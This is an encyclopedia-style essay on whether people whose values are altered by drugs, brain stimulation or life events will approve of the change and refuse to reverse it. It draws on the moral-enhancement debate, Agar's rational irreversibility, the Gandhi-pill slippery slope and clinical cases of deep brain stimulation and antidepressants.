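# Whether people with altered values will approve of the alteration and refuse to undo it

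## Changing a person's values and then judging the change

A drug, a brain implant or a course of electrical stimulation may change what a person cares about. War, religious conversion and the birth of a child also change people's priorities. A person who later asks whether such a change was for the better will judge it by the values she now has. Someone whom a drug has made more generous, for example, will tend to value generosity highly and be glad of the drug. She may also refuse a treatment that would restore her old outlook. People disagree about how much her approval should count, both in her own decision beforehand and in the decisions of others who have the power to change her back.

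The "earlier self" and "later self" are the same person before and after the change. "Later approval" means that the later self, judging by its own values, prefers that the change happened. "Reversal" means a second intervention that restores the earlier values.

### Moral enhancement

The problem is sharpest in the debate about moral enhancement, which covers interventions, usually biomedical, meant to give a person morally better motives or dispositions. In an early definition, the philosopher Thomas Douglas wrote in *Moral Enhancement* (2008) that a person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that makes it reasonable to expect her future motives, taken together, to be morally better than they would otherwise have been. He defines motives as the mental or neural states that cause a person to act unless opposing motives prevent it.

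Douglas's definition of enhancement compares whole sets of motives, so a single motive can get worse as long as the total improves. It also depends on what one could reasonably expect, so an alteration that disappoints may still have been an enhancement. Self-education can meet the definition, and so can a pill. Despite the name, Douglas does not claim that the enhanced person has a better character or will act better.

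Philosophers disagree about what makes a motive good, and Douglas does not say. Some value correct reasoning and others sympathy, and the best motive may depend on a person's role (legal reasoning for a judge, love for a parent). Douglas avoids this disagreement by choosing emotions that hardly anyone would defend, such as aversion to a racial group or the impulse to violence at a slight provocation. These emotions are bad motives in themselves, or they interfere with both sympathy and reasoning. In the test case, a man called Smith will have some bad motives unless he takes a pill that weakens such emotions. The pill has no side effects, and Smith chooses freely and for the best possible reasons. Douglas concludes that Smith would probably do nothing wrong in taking it.

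A critic might say that the pill would change characteristics central to who Smith is. Douglas replies that we plausibly have reason to preserve such characteristics only if they have some positive value, and that Smith's hostile emotions need not have any. This seems right for racial aversion. But the reply depends on being able to tell which traits have value, and a person may judge a trait such as special devotion to their own children differently before and after the treatment.

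Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, the best-known advocates of moral enhancement by biomedical means, propose a more ambitious change to reduce the risk of catastrophe. They argue that human moral psychology developed in small groups with simple tools, whose members could affect only their surroundings and the near future, and that technology has since advanced faster than that psychology. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) list nuclear and biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and cyberterrorism among the means by which a few people could destroy life on Earth. They add that harming is easier than helping, since most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but very few ever get the chance to save as many. In a large population, then, a tiny fraction of malicious people is enough to cause a catastrophe.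 The worst case is what they call ultimate harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on the planet impossible for ever.

In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu (2012) trace climate change and global poverty to failings that nearly everyone shares: too little concern for strangers, too much for the present, and a weak sense of responsibility for what one merely allows to happen. They doubt that teaching can correct these failings in time, because people have improved only modestly in the 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers. So they want research into drugs and genetic methods that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, alongside moral education.

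In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) say that research on moral enhancement is in its infancy, and their leading example shows why. The hormone oxytocin, which can be given as a nasal spray, promotes trust and sympathy, but apparently more towards members of one's own group. They also acknowledge a "bootstrapping" problem: morally imperfect people would have to administer the enhancement and might misuse it.

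Smith's pill removes something that few people would want to keep. Persson and Savulescu, however, want to widen a concern that is naturally limited to relatives, friends and people in plain sight, and many people see their special concern for their families, at least, as part of what is good about themselves.

### Changes that alter the standard of judgement

Suppose a drug improves a woman's memory. She can judge whether it worked by the standard she would have used before taking it, which is whether she remembers more and whether that helps with the things she wanted to do. Her opinion of the drug might still change after she takes it, perhaps because she now remembers things she would rather forget, but she would be applying the same standard with different information. A drug that makes her care more about strangers also changes the standard she uses to judge its effects.

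Many cases fall in between, and some of what is called moral enhancement belongs with the memory drug. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) discusses weakness of will. A person is convinced that she ought to help the global poor, feels some sympathy for them, and spends the money on herself. If a drug strengthens her sympathy until she does what she already thought right, her earlier self has no grounds for complaint, since she is doing better by her earlier standard too. In Persson and Savulescu's general account, moral reasoning settles what one ought to do, including how far altruism should reach, and biomedical means supply the motivation to do it. Their long-standing critic John Harris, in *Moral Blindness* (2016), identifies the distinction this relies on, between ensuring an improvement in morality and making people more motivated to be moral, and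 remarks that their original 2008 paper had not highlighted it.

The division is probably less clean in practice. How strongly a stranger's suffering moves a person affects how much it seems to matter compared with other things, so a drug aimed at her motivation can also shift her judgement. A recent experiment provides a very small example of a shift in the weighing itself. Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, had participants choose repeatedly between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. During the task, electrodes on the scalp passed a weak alternating current through a frontal and a parietal region of the brain, timed to synchronise their rhythms. Participants chose the more generous option 16% of the time under this stimulation, compared with 15% under a sham version and 14% at a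 control frequency.

That is a slight effect, and the researchers measured it only during stimulation. In the model that best fit the choices, the weight people put on the other person's payoff rose from 0.13 to 0.15, while their consistency in acting on their preferences did not change. This suggests that the current altered the preferences themselves. A weight inferred from choices about small sums is very different from a considered value, but a drug that altered people's standards would have to change this sort of quantity by much more, and permanently.

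Owen Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, makes a related distinction based on who decides the outcome. In direct enhancement, the enhancer decides which beliefs, motives or actions are correct and changes the person to match. Indirect enhancement improves the processes by which people reach moral conclusions, such as their reasoning, and leaves the conclusions open. Either may change a person's values, but after indirect enhancement she can at least point to the reasoning behind the change, and her earlier self might have followed that reasoning.

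Schaefer objects that direct enhancement suppresses dissent, which a society needs to discover its moral mistakes. The objection concerns large programmes and mostly leaves aside individuals who choose enhancement for themselves, but a similar problem can arise for one person. If the change was a mistake, her earlier self was best placed to object, and the treatment has removed the values that would have led her to do so.

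### Ana's drug

Suppose Ana is devoted to her family and gives a modest amount to charity. She can take a drug that would make her weigh strangers' interests as heavily as her family's. Suppose also that we could score each of her possible lives out of ten, once by her current values and once by the values the drug would give her.

| | Life without the drug | Life with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by her earlier values | 8 | 5 |
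| Scored by her later values | 3 | 9 |

The unchanged life is clearly better by Ana's earlier values. The changed life still gets a 5 because she does some good in it, but in that life she sees her children as just two people among billions. By her later values, the changed life is excellent and the unchanged life is poor, because she spends it on a few people who were mostly doing well already. Ana will therefore be content with her choice whether she takes the drug or declines it.

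Each score represents how good a life is, all things considered, as judged by someone with the values in question. The scores do not measure happiness or moral merit. Moral merit can differ from a person's own good, and *Moral enhancement and the good life* (2018) discusses changes that make people morally better but can reasonably be expected to leave them worse off.

It is debatable whether Ana's drug would be a moral enhancement, and the example depends on that. A utilitarian, who wants things to go as well as possible for as many as possible and gives relatives no special standing, could welcome it. Persson and Savulescu accept that a stronger sense of justice would weaken family ties, but only to the extent that those ties produce nepotism or unjust favouritism, and Ana's drug would go further. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* (2017) proposes a minimal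 test: an enhancement must make a person more likely to consider someone else's welfare without making her less likely to consider anyone else's. Ana's drug might pass if it made her care about strangers as much as she already cares about her family, but it would fail if it made her care less about her family. As Schaefer points out, even people who agree that altruism is good disagree about how much of it morality demands. So there is no settled verdict on the drug to check either Ana's opinion against.

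The two rankings depend only on the order of the numbers within each row, so if every number in the bottom row were doubled, each self would still prefer its own condition. Arguing that the change is worth making because the later self gains 6 points and the earlier self loses only 3 requires assuming that both rows use the same scale. That assumption is examined later, together with the philosopher L. A. Paul's account of choices that change the chooser.

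### Approval that the change itself produces

Suppose Ana takes the drug. A year later, a friend asks whether she regrets it, and she says it was the best decision of her life. The friend may well be unconvinced, because Ana is judging the drug by values that the drug gave her. She might have said the same about a drug with the opposite effect, one that left her caring about nobody outside her family.

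*Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?* (Varelius, 2019) calls neuroenhancement self-validating when it changes someone's personality in significant ways that she did not foresee, and she endorses her new self because the intervention changed her. Ana knows in advance what her drug will do, so she falls outside this strict definition, but Varelius holds that the same considerations apply to a fully informed case. In Varelius's example, Kelly uses neuroscientific means to become more creative, quicker and more cheerful, and finds that she also sees the world differently and wants different things. She is pleased with the result, but her spouse, Larry, thinks that she is pleased only because the procedure made her so. Varelius quotes the bioethicist Karsten Witt, who had made the same complaint about a patient whose brain stimulation altered both his personality and his opinion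 of the alteration. Witt thought the approval was not the patient's own, because he had no more control over it than over the change.

Varelius disagrees, using a second story about the same couple. Some years earlier, Larry gave up junk food, took up jogging and yoga, and started sleeping eight hours a night. Like Kelly, he became more creative and cheerful, and his personality changed in ways he had not expected but now liked. Diet and exercise affected his brain without going through his reasoning, just as Kelly's procedure affected hers. Few people would deny that Larry's contentment is his own. His change was slower and took more effort, but Varelius sees no reason why speed or effort should determine whether a person's approval is their own. If Larry's approval is autonomous, meaning roughly that it is informed and free of control by others, then Kelly's can be too.

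This is persuasive as an argument about autonomy, but it does little to reassure Ana's friend, who had a different doubt. A person's approval can be their own and still be mistaken. If Larry's new regime had made him colder towards other people and quite satisfied to be so, his satisfaction would be just as much his own, but nobody would take it as a sign that he had improved.

The worry about self-certifying change therefore needs splitting up, because it runs together three questions that call for different kinds of answer.

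- **Will the later self approve?** This is largely a matter of psychological fact. Ana's 9 is a stipulation, and real people may turn out otherwise. Varelius allows for patients who reject their new selves because of the intervention, and for others who cannot make up their minds. There is also a philosophical claim to consider, Nicholas Agar's, that some changes leave the changed person without any reason to undo them.
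- **Is that approval evidence that the change was good?** Here the facts about what people say afterwards are not enough. One has to know whether the later self is in a better position to judge than the earlier one, or merely in a different position.
- **Does it bind others who could reverse the change?** Suppose that Ana's doctor has an antidote and that her family begs the doctor to use it. The doctor might think that Ana's enthusiasm proves nothing about the drug and still have no right to treat her against her will, much as doctors may not medicate a competent adult out of a foolish religion. Or the doctor might think that the refusal carries less authority than usual, because the drug produced it.

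## Transformative changes that the changed person has no reason to undo

After a few years, Ana might stop approving of her drug, miss her old outlook and ask her doctor for the antidote. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that some changes leave a person with no reason to undo them. His book *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) is mainly about intelligence and lifespan. Agar favours moderate enhancement, which keeps abilities within or close to what humans can now achieve, and rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond that. Blackford (2021) recounts in *Destiny and Desire* that Agar had earlier marked the limit with Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who died at 122. But much of Agar's objection to radical enhancement is that it would change what people value, and this objection is relevant to Ana's drug too.

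### Agar's argument

Agar calls a change to a person's mind or body transformative when it warrants a large shift in how they evaluate their experiences, beliefs or achievements. *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"* (McBain, 2014) describes such a change as both causing and justifying the shift. The legal scholar John Danaher gives an everyday example in an article for the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology. He had cycled 120 kilometres that morning and thought it a real achievement. If he were vastly stronger, he would find the ride trivial, and he would be right, because such a ride would not be an achievement for him.

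Suppose instead that a hypnotist made Danaher despise the ride while it stayed just as hard for him. His opinion would have changed with nothing to justify it, so the change would not be transformative in Agar's sense. It is unclear whether the change caused by Ana's drug is transformative. Her greater sympathy for strangers may justify valuing their welfare more, or the drug may simply have made her value it more without justification. Either way, she will see no reason to reverse the change.

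Agar's main illustration is the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take people over while they sleep. These "pod people" keep their victims' memories but feel no love, ambition or faith, and they set out to convert everyone else. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, reads Agar as making two claims with the film. The first is that being a pod person is not objectively bad, since pod people are satisfied with their lives and glad to be free of troublesome emotions. The second is that it would still be a mistake for a human to become one, even a human who knew that they would afterwards have reason to be glad.

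In order, the argument runs:

1. Some changes cause and warrant a broad shift in what a person values.
2. After some of these changes, the person has no reason, by the new standards, to undo them.
3. The person's later contentment therefore cannot show that the change was not a mistake.
4. Beforehand, the person should judge the change by the values they have at that time.
5. By those values some changes are for the worse, and the person should refuse them, however glad they would be afterwards.

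Agar adds that radical enhancement is a change for the worse for nearly all of us.

### Rational irreversibility

A change that fits the second step is "rationally irreversible", meaning that the changed person has no reason to undo it even if she can. Ana's doctor has the antidote, but by her later values taking it would swap a life that scores 9 for one that scores 3. Someone with a permanent tattoo, by contrast, may have excellent reasons to want it gone but no way to remove it.

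Having no reason to undo a change is also different from refusing to undo it. In the same IEET article, Danaher compares Agar's problem to a game that a would-be smoker plays against their future self. The present self would enjoy smoking now but cares more about long-term health. The future self, once addicted, would rather go on smoking. The present self should therefore treat the future self as a competitor, and either never start or limit what the future self can do. The comparison explains why the earlier self might want to act first. But unlike pod people, who have no reason to change back, many smokers still value their health and wish they had never started, so they have a reason to quit even when they don't act on it.

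Rational irreversibility matters because people usually protect themselves against bad decisions by trying something and backing out if it goes badly. That works only if the person can still recognise a bad result. After a rationally irreversible change, the trial will look like a success to the changed person, even if their earlier self would have disagreed. As McBain puts it, the person may no longer be in a position to see the error.

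The second step does depend on how much of the person changes. Pod people lose nearly everything that could have given them a reason to return. But a drug that altered Ana's concern for strangers might not affect her honesty or her respect for promises. If she had promised her husband to take the antidote after a year, she would have a reason to take it, even though she now thought her old life much worse. So a change in some of a person's values is not necessarily rationally irreversible.

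### Why refuse a change that one would be glad of?

Agar (2018), in *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, holds that a woman who is certain she would be happy as a pod person should still not welcome the change, because her attitudes before a transformation take priority over the ones she predicts having after it. She now cares about her husband and her work, and learning that she would come to enjoy spending her days converting the neighbours does not make her want to do it.

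Agar and McDonald (2017), in *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job*, single out relationships with other people. They think the risk of losing these gives almost all humans a compelling reason to reject too much enhancement. The biblical Job loses ten children and later has ten more, but few parents would think the second ten made up for losing the first.

Davies explains this attitude with an idea from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a "conservative bias" towards existing things of value. Suppose we could destroy a beautiful statue and use the material to make a better one. The total value would rise, but Cohen thought we would still have some reason to keep the statue we have. A large enough gain can outweigh this bias. Davies thinks most people hold it more firmly about close relationships than about many other things. Someone who would drop a friend as soon as a better one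 came along probably doesn't understand friendship.

This gives Ana a reason to decline the drug, and that reason does not depend on comparing the 8 in one row of her table with the 9 in the other. Even if the changed life were better on some common scale, she could still want to keep her attachment to these particular children. But this reason is weaker for some people. Davies points out that some do not think of their relationships as central to who they are, and others dislike who they are and would welcome a thorough change.

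Davies also doubts some of Agar's predictions. Agar thinks that if both members of a couple became radically more intelligent, their interests would probably pull them apart. Davies replies that two music lovers might lose interest in Bach and take up music too complex to imagine now, but they would probably still be music lovers. When one partner develops dementia, the relationship changes a great deal but does not necessarily lose its value.

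Another of Agar's arguments, which Danaher sets out for the IEET, concerns memory. People rebuild the past from fragments, using their present knowledge and interests. A radically enhanced person might find their earlier life too trivial to rebuild, and the connection that made it *their* life would weaken. Agar takes an example from Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, in which a woman called Anaplian leaves a society with sixteenth-century technology, undergoes many enhancements, and cares less and less about who she was. He claims only that this could happen to us and that we should avoid the risk. The example is awkward for him because Anaplian's society was backward and patriarchal, so caring less about the person it made her might well have been an improvement.

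### Growing up

Hardly any adult would take a pill to get back the values they had at six. Growing up therefore looks about as rationally irreversible as becoming a pod person, so irreversibility alone cannot make a change bad. McBain reports that Agar responds by distinguishing positive transformative changes, such as a child's maturing, from negative ones. After a negative change, a person evaluates the experiences, beliefs and achievements that make up their life in a worse way than before.

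Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who defend enhancement, argue the opposite from the example of growing up. Children lose interests they love when they become adults, yet nearly all of them are later glad to have grown up, so a second such change might also be worth the loss. Danaher (2014) sets out Agar's answer in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood*. For Agar, adulthood is the stage at which a being can make final plans about its own life and nobody has higher authority over its basic values. Childhood prepares for that stage, so a child's wishes about the direction of its life lack authority. The child should therefore defer to the adult it will become, but the adult need not defer to a posthuman, someone whose abilities are far beyond the human range.

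Danaher objects that this nearly settles the matter by definition, since Agar defines adulthood as the stage after which no further change of values has authority. Danaher also doubts that one period of a person's life has authority over another, except in cases such as an illness that takes away the capacity to decide.

In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) replied that an adult self's authority over the child comes from rational capacities. Parents should stop an eight-year-old from marrying or joining the army because the future adult will be better informed and might reject the choice. Agar said children could escape this authority by resolving not to grow up, but most want to grow up. An adult with no plans for radical enhancement has, in effect, resolved not to become posthuman, so she can ignore what a posthuman would think of her marriage or her love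 of Jane Austen.

Agar's reasoning has an odd result. Suppose a drug could stop a child's development at eight, and a child sincerely wanted to take it. By his reasoning, there would be no future adult for her to defer to. Almost any parent would still refuse, believing that growing up is good for her whatever she now thinks. If the parent is right, something other than a person's present wishes can make a transformative change positive. Agar could answer that an adult can judge such things and an eight-year-old cannot yet, but a far more intelligent being might think that the adult cannot yet judge them either.

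### Worse by whose standard?

Agar does not believe there is a neutral standard for judging whether such a change is negative. In his letter to Danaher, he writes that there is "nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman", and that he thinks the same about being a chimpanzee. He thinks becoming either one would be imprudent for him because of his particular values. "Negative" therefore means negative by the values that a person holds before the change.

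By the same reasoning, pod people could justify staying as they are. If a doctor discovered a cure, a pod person who gave priority to his present attitudes would refuse it, and by Agar's rule he would be right. Because the rule tends to favour whichever self is making the choice, an outsider cannot use it to decide which of the two ought to exist.

In his books, Agar tries to strengthen his argument by appealing to values that suit human beings as a species. Two of his critics doubt that this helps. One of them, Blackford, agrees with him that no values are objectively authoritative, but finds little that all humans share beyond love of kin, some empathy, and a concern for survival and security. He adds that if we found a richer set of shared values, it might include impatience with human limits, which would count in favour of enhancement.

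Davies thinks the appeal to species is unnecessary, and replaces it with the values that matter most to the individual. He imagines a young radical who fears that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalism is quite human, but she still has reason to resist the change, or at least to make capitalist ambitions harder for her later self to satisfy. But a person whose emotions have only tormented them might not lose much by joining the pod people. This seems to improve on Agar's version. Ana's devotion to her family matters to her decision because it is hers, and it would matter just as much if most humans did not share it.

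However, bad values can also be personal and deeply held. A white segregationist in Alabama in 1960 might have correctly predicted that civil rights reform would change what white Southerners cared about, and that their grandchildren would be glad of the change and see no reason to go back. By his own values, this change would be for the worse. He could have compared the reformers to body snatchers, and Davies's version of the argument would seem to give him a reason to resist them.

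Agar can reply that his argument is about prudence, meaning what is good for a person according to their own values, and that the segregationist might still be morally required to lose something he valued. The reply is consistent, but it limits the argument's use in the debate about moral enhancement, where the usual reason for intervening is that people's present values or motives are defective. Agar's rule would let Smith take Douglas's pill because Smith already wants to be rid of his bad motives, but a man who was proud of his racial aversion would have no such reason to take it.

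A person's present values can also favour changing those values. When Danaher suggested that radical enhancement might be the only way to avoid death, Agar agreed that it can be right to accept one risk of death to escape a greater one, as when someone jumps from a car heading for a cliff. Agar also wrote that people should have posthuman children if that were the only way to prevent an apocalypse. Persson and Savulescu offer a similar reason for moral enhancement. Someone who loves her children and takes the threat of ultimate harm seriously might accept a weaker attachment to them to keep them alive.

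Blackford finds it plausible that we can only choose by our present desires and values, but he thinks those values already include some openness to change. People have children, train as doctors and join the army, knowing that their priorities will change. They would be making a mistake by their own standards if they also valued keeping their values exactly as they are, but few people do. He points out that if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have blocked changes that we now welcome, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos.

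That openness has limits, and the person's other values set them. Someone may be willing to become a parent without knowing what sort of parent they will be, and still be unwilling to become a person who enjoys cruelty. Ana might happily let a drug make her care more about strangers and refuse one that made her care less about her children. Blackford therefore does not think that openness settles the case of radical enhancement. A medical student can look at doctors and get some idea, however imperfect, of what she will turn into. Nobody can yet look at a radically enhanced person. (L. A. Paul argues that even familiar changes such as parenthood leave much that one cannot know beforehand.)

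Bostrom would question the whole contrast between present and later values, since he thinks we may be able to fully appreciate some of our own ideals only after enhancement. If so, a person who consults her present values carefully may find that they include ideals she cannot yet fully appreciate.

### Changing a little at a time

Blackford recommends moving in steps, with a chance to take stock after each. Danaher likewise asks why the change to a posthuman state could not be gradual, with each stage keeping a strong link to the one before. An infant becomes an adult this way, and nobody thinks the adult has replaced the infant in some sinister sense.

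Agar replied with the example of dementia. Sudden dementia is more frightening than gradual dementia, but we should want to prevent both. He is right that a bad outcome is still bad when it happens gradually. But nearly everyone agrees that dementia is bad, including most people in its early stages, and it destroys the capacities that Agar thinks give a person authority over their own life. Danaher was asking about a change whose outcome is disputed, and the example does not show that a gradual version of that change would be a loss.

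A defender of enhancement could also propose spreading the change over many generations. Each person would receive only a modest improvement, early in life, before they had settled values to lose. Society would pause after each round and could decide to stop. After enough rounds, people would be radically enhanced by our standards, though no adult would have gone through a transformative change. This avoids most of Agar's argument about individuals, because nobody gives up a life they already value. But at every pause, the people deciding whether to continue would judge by values that the earlier rounds had helped to form, so the first generation could not rely on them to stop where it would have stopped.

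A LessWrong contributor called erratio describes the simpler of two thought experiments about Mohandas Gandhi, the Indian leader famous for non-violence. A pill would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi and leave his other values unchanged. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want his future self to do things that he is not comfortable with now. His reason differs a little from Agar's for refusing to become a pod person, since Agar is mostly concerned with what the changed person would lose from their own life, whereas Gandhi is concerned about the people he would kill. Ana has reasons of both kinds, because the drug would take away a relationship that she values and might deprive her children of a devoted mother.

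In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) imagines offering Gandhi, who would refuse the full pill even for a million dollars, the same sum to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1%. Gandhi accepts, since he could give the money to charity and perhaps save lives. After some thought he might be willing to take five such pills, believing that at 95% of his original reluctance he could still be sure of remaining a pacifist. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95% and cares slightly less about pacifism. Alexander supposes that each Gandhi is comfortable with dropping another five points, but no more.

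| Gandhi's reluctance when he decides | He would accept a fall to | He would reject a fall to |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 85% |
| 90% | 85% | 80% |

The original Gandhi rejects 90%, but the 95% Gandhi accepts it, and so on down the table. After a hundred pills and a hundred million dollars, he has no reluctance left. Each Gandhi approved of the next few pills, but the original Gandhi would have been horrified by the result. Stopping to reflect after every five pills would therefore help only if he kept judging himself by his original standard, and the pills make him less inclined to do that.

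One response is to refuse the first pill, treating it as a decision about the entire series. Alexander finds this too strict, because a Gandhi with 99% of his reluctance might behave almost exactly as before and would have a million dollars to give away. He suggests that Gandhi choose a stopping point in advance and bind himself to it. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or hand his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a "Schelling fence", after the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a point people can settle on because it stands out. The 95% Gandhi would like to move the fence to 90%, so the penalty has to be one he still cares about.

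Ana could do something similar if her drug came in small doses. Before the first dose, she could write down what would count as going too far, such as missing her daughter's birthday to work an extra shift at a food bank, and agree to stop if it happened. That would protect her current values, but it would also hold her to them if they were mistaken, and the segregationist could have made the same kind of agreement to protect his.

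## Do people whose values were altered approve and refuse to go back?

To find out whether real people would be as content as Ana with a drug like hers, researchers would have to make a lasting change to healthy volunteers' moral values, wait until they had settled into the new ones, and then offer to reverse the change. Nobody appears to have done this, and an ethics committee would probably forbid it, since any volunteer who declined the offer would be permanently changed.

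The closest evidence comes from patients whose treatment altered their mood or personality, from psychologists' experiments on attitudes, and from drug trials. Some of these people wanted to keep the change, some disliked it, and some do not seem to have noticed it.

New values are only one possible reason for refusing to go back. Suppose Ana turns down the antidote. She may care about strangers as much as she says and refuse for that reason. She may have forgotten how she used to feel and think there is little to go back to. She may prefer whatever situation she is in, as many people do. Or the drug may have left her unable to see what it has done to her. Several of these could be true at once, but only new values would make her change rationally irreversible in Agar's sense.

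### Patients with brain stimulators

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver an electric current to the brain. It mostly treats Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, but it can also affect mood and personality. Doctors can adjust the current or switch it off, and most of the effect wears off within hours of switching it off. They can therefore ask a patient changed by stimulation whether she wants to change back, which is impossible after most other changes.

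*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after his operation, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. His doctors could restore his insight by adjusting the current, but this left him bedridden, and no setting in between made him both lucid and mobile. He had to choose between a nursing home, where he would be lucid but severely disabled, and a psychiatric ward, where he would be manic but able to move and largely look after himself, and he chose the ward.

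The man's doctors gave him this choice with the stimulation off, when they considered him competent, so this was not a manic man refusing to give up his mania. He was in the same position as Ana deciding whether to take the drug, and the case doesn't show what he would have chosen while manic. He also had a good reason other than liking mania. As Meier and D'Sa (2025) put it in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, he gave up his competence to be relieved of his parkinsonism.

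Another patient, a 33-year-old German with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, asked for more stimulation than his doctor thought wise. The science writer Lone Frank describes his case in *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, published in Nautilus. The man had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When his battery needed changing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from one to five volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of ten. At one volt, his happiness was around 2 and his anxiety was 8. At four volts, his happiness was 10 and his anxiety was gone, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At five volts, he felt an ecstasy that was almost out of control, and his anxiety rose to 7.

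Synofzik and the patient settled on three volts, which left the patient roughly normal on both scales. The next day, the patient asked to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and the patient gave in, though he later stopped coming to his check-ups.

He made this request at three volts, in a fairly ordinary mood, so euphoria probably wasn't clouding his judgement. But he was asking for a pleasant feeling he remembered from the day before, and people can want that without any change in their values. He also did not approve of everything the current did to him, since he could tell that five volts was too much.

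The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a Dutch newspaper about a young woman who came closer to refusing reversal. Stimulation had not yet relieved her compulsions, but at one setting she suddenly felt very happy and begged him to leave it there. He switched the device off, saying that his job was to rid her of her complaints and not to make her happy. She made the request under the influence of the stimulation, but here too the change was in her mood, and someone who has been ill for years hardly needs new values to want to stay happy. Her opinion a week later, with the device off, would have been more informative.

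Frank also retells a case from 1986 in which a patient's priorities changed drastically. An American woman had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and she controlled the stimulation, which she found erotic, with a button. Over two years, she lost interest in her husband and children, often neglected to wash, and spent whole days pressing the button, until she had an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. She sought help only when her family urged her to. Her behaviour shows how badly she wanted the stimulation, but, like the smoker who still values his health, she may not have thought that her life was better for it.

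Other patients are unhappy after stimulation even when it works. In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006), Michael Schüpbach and colleagues assessed 29 patients before surgery and again 18 to 24 months later. The patients moved much better and reported a better quality of life, but their social adjustment did not improve. Conflicts arose in 17 of 24 marriages. Only 9 of the 16 patients who were working before surgery went back to work. In long interviews, patients described trouble with how they saw themselves and their bodies.

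These patients did not simply welcome whatever changes the electrodes caused in them. But Schüpbach and colleagues did not measure values, and a patient can be unhappy with a changed life without wanting the old illness back. Sudden recovery might also strain a marriage in which one partner has spent years caring for the other, even if the electrodes did not change the patient's personality.

It is also unclear how often stimulation changes personality. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) say that earlier critics raised important questions about how much evidence ethicists have that it does. The literature is short of data. A 2025 review, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, covered 77 publications, of which 65 were opinion pieces or reviews,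 10 were interview studies, and only 2 were original articles with quantitative data.

### Coming off a drug

Peter Kramer, an American psychiatrist, wrote about a patient he called Tess in *Listening to Prozac* (1993). Prozac relieved her depression and also made her more confident and sociable than before. Kramer later took her off it. She did well for some months and then told him that she was not herself, although she was much like the person she had been for most of her life.

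Tess is unusually good evidence of approval because she was off Prozac when she said this. She had experienced both conditions and wanted the altered one back, which could not easily be explained by an effect of the drug on her insight or by a preference for things as they were. However, her depression may have been returning, and almost anyone would want to be rid of that. Her case also concerns confidence and ease with other people more than moral values.

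Other patients stop taking an antidepressant because they dislike how it has changed them. Jonathan Price, Victoria Cole and Guy Goodwin interviewed people who had taken drugs in the same class as Prozac for *Emotional side-effects of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors* (2009). Some said that their emotions had become blunted, that they cared less about other people or their responsibilities, or that their personality had changed. These effects influenced some people's decisions about whether to keep taking the drug.

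A person who is troubled by caring less must still value caring. The drug has weakened her feeling but not the standard she judges it by. This partial change gives her a reason to go back, just as Ana's promise to her husband to take the antidote after a year gives Ana one. A drug that also removed the standard would produce fewer complaints, but that would be poor evidence that it was harmless.

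Stories like these also show that questioning only people who still take a drug would overstate how satisfied everyone who tried it was, because those who hated the change have often stopped taking it.

### Changes that the person does not notice

A person cannot object to a change that she has not noticed. In *Moral Enhancement: Do Means Matter Morally*, Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer (2015) worry that "passive" interventions might cause changes that are partly or wholly hidden from her, and that she might accept these without reflection. Such interventions include drugs and electrodes, which, unlike moral argument, work without the person's own reasoning or practice. They add that Parkinson's patients' reports after brain stimulation seem to include personality changes that the patients immediately accepted as part of themselves, with no sense of a break.

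The philosopher Simon Gaus, whose comments they were answering, doubted that a large change could stay hidden. People often notice that they have changed because some of their attitudes have shifted and now conflict with the rest. If an intervention altered all of them at once, no such conflict would arise. But the person would still remember what she used to do and say, and Gaus points out that the more her outlook had changed, the more of those memories would clash with it. Ana might feel no inner conflict about missing her daughter's birthday, but she would remember that she had never missed one before.

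Focquaert and Schermer accept this, but caution that the intervention might affect memory too, or that the new self might denounce the old one and try to forget it. They add that a person who does notice an abrupt break may find it puzzling and upsetting, so they recommend warning people beforehand and counselling them afterwards.

People remember their past attitudes less reliably than Gaus's argument requires. In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their views on various issues, including busing to integrate schools. Some days later, the students discussed busing in small groups, and in each group a well-prepared accomplice of the researchers argued against their position. Many changed their minds. When asked to recall their original answers, the students remembered them as closer to their new opinions than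 they had been.

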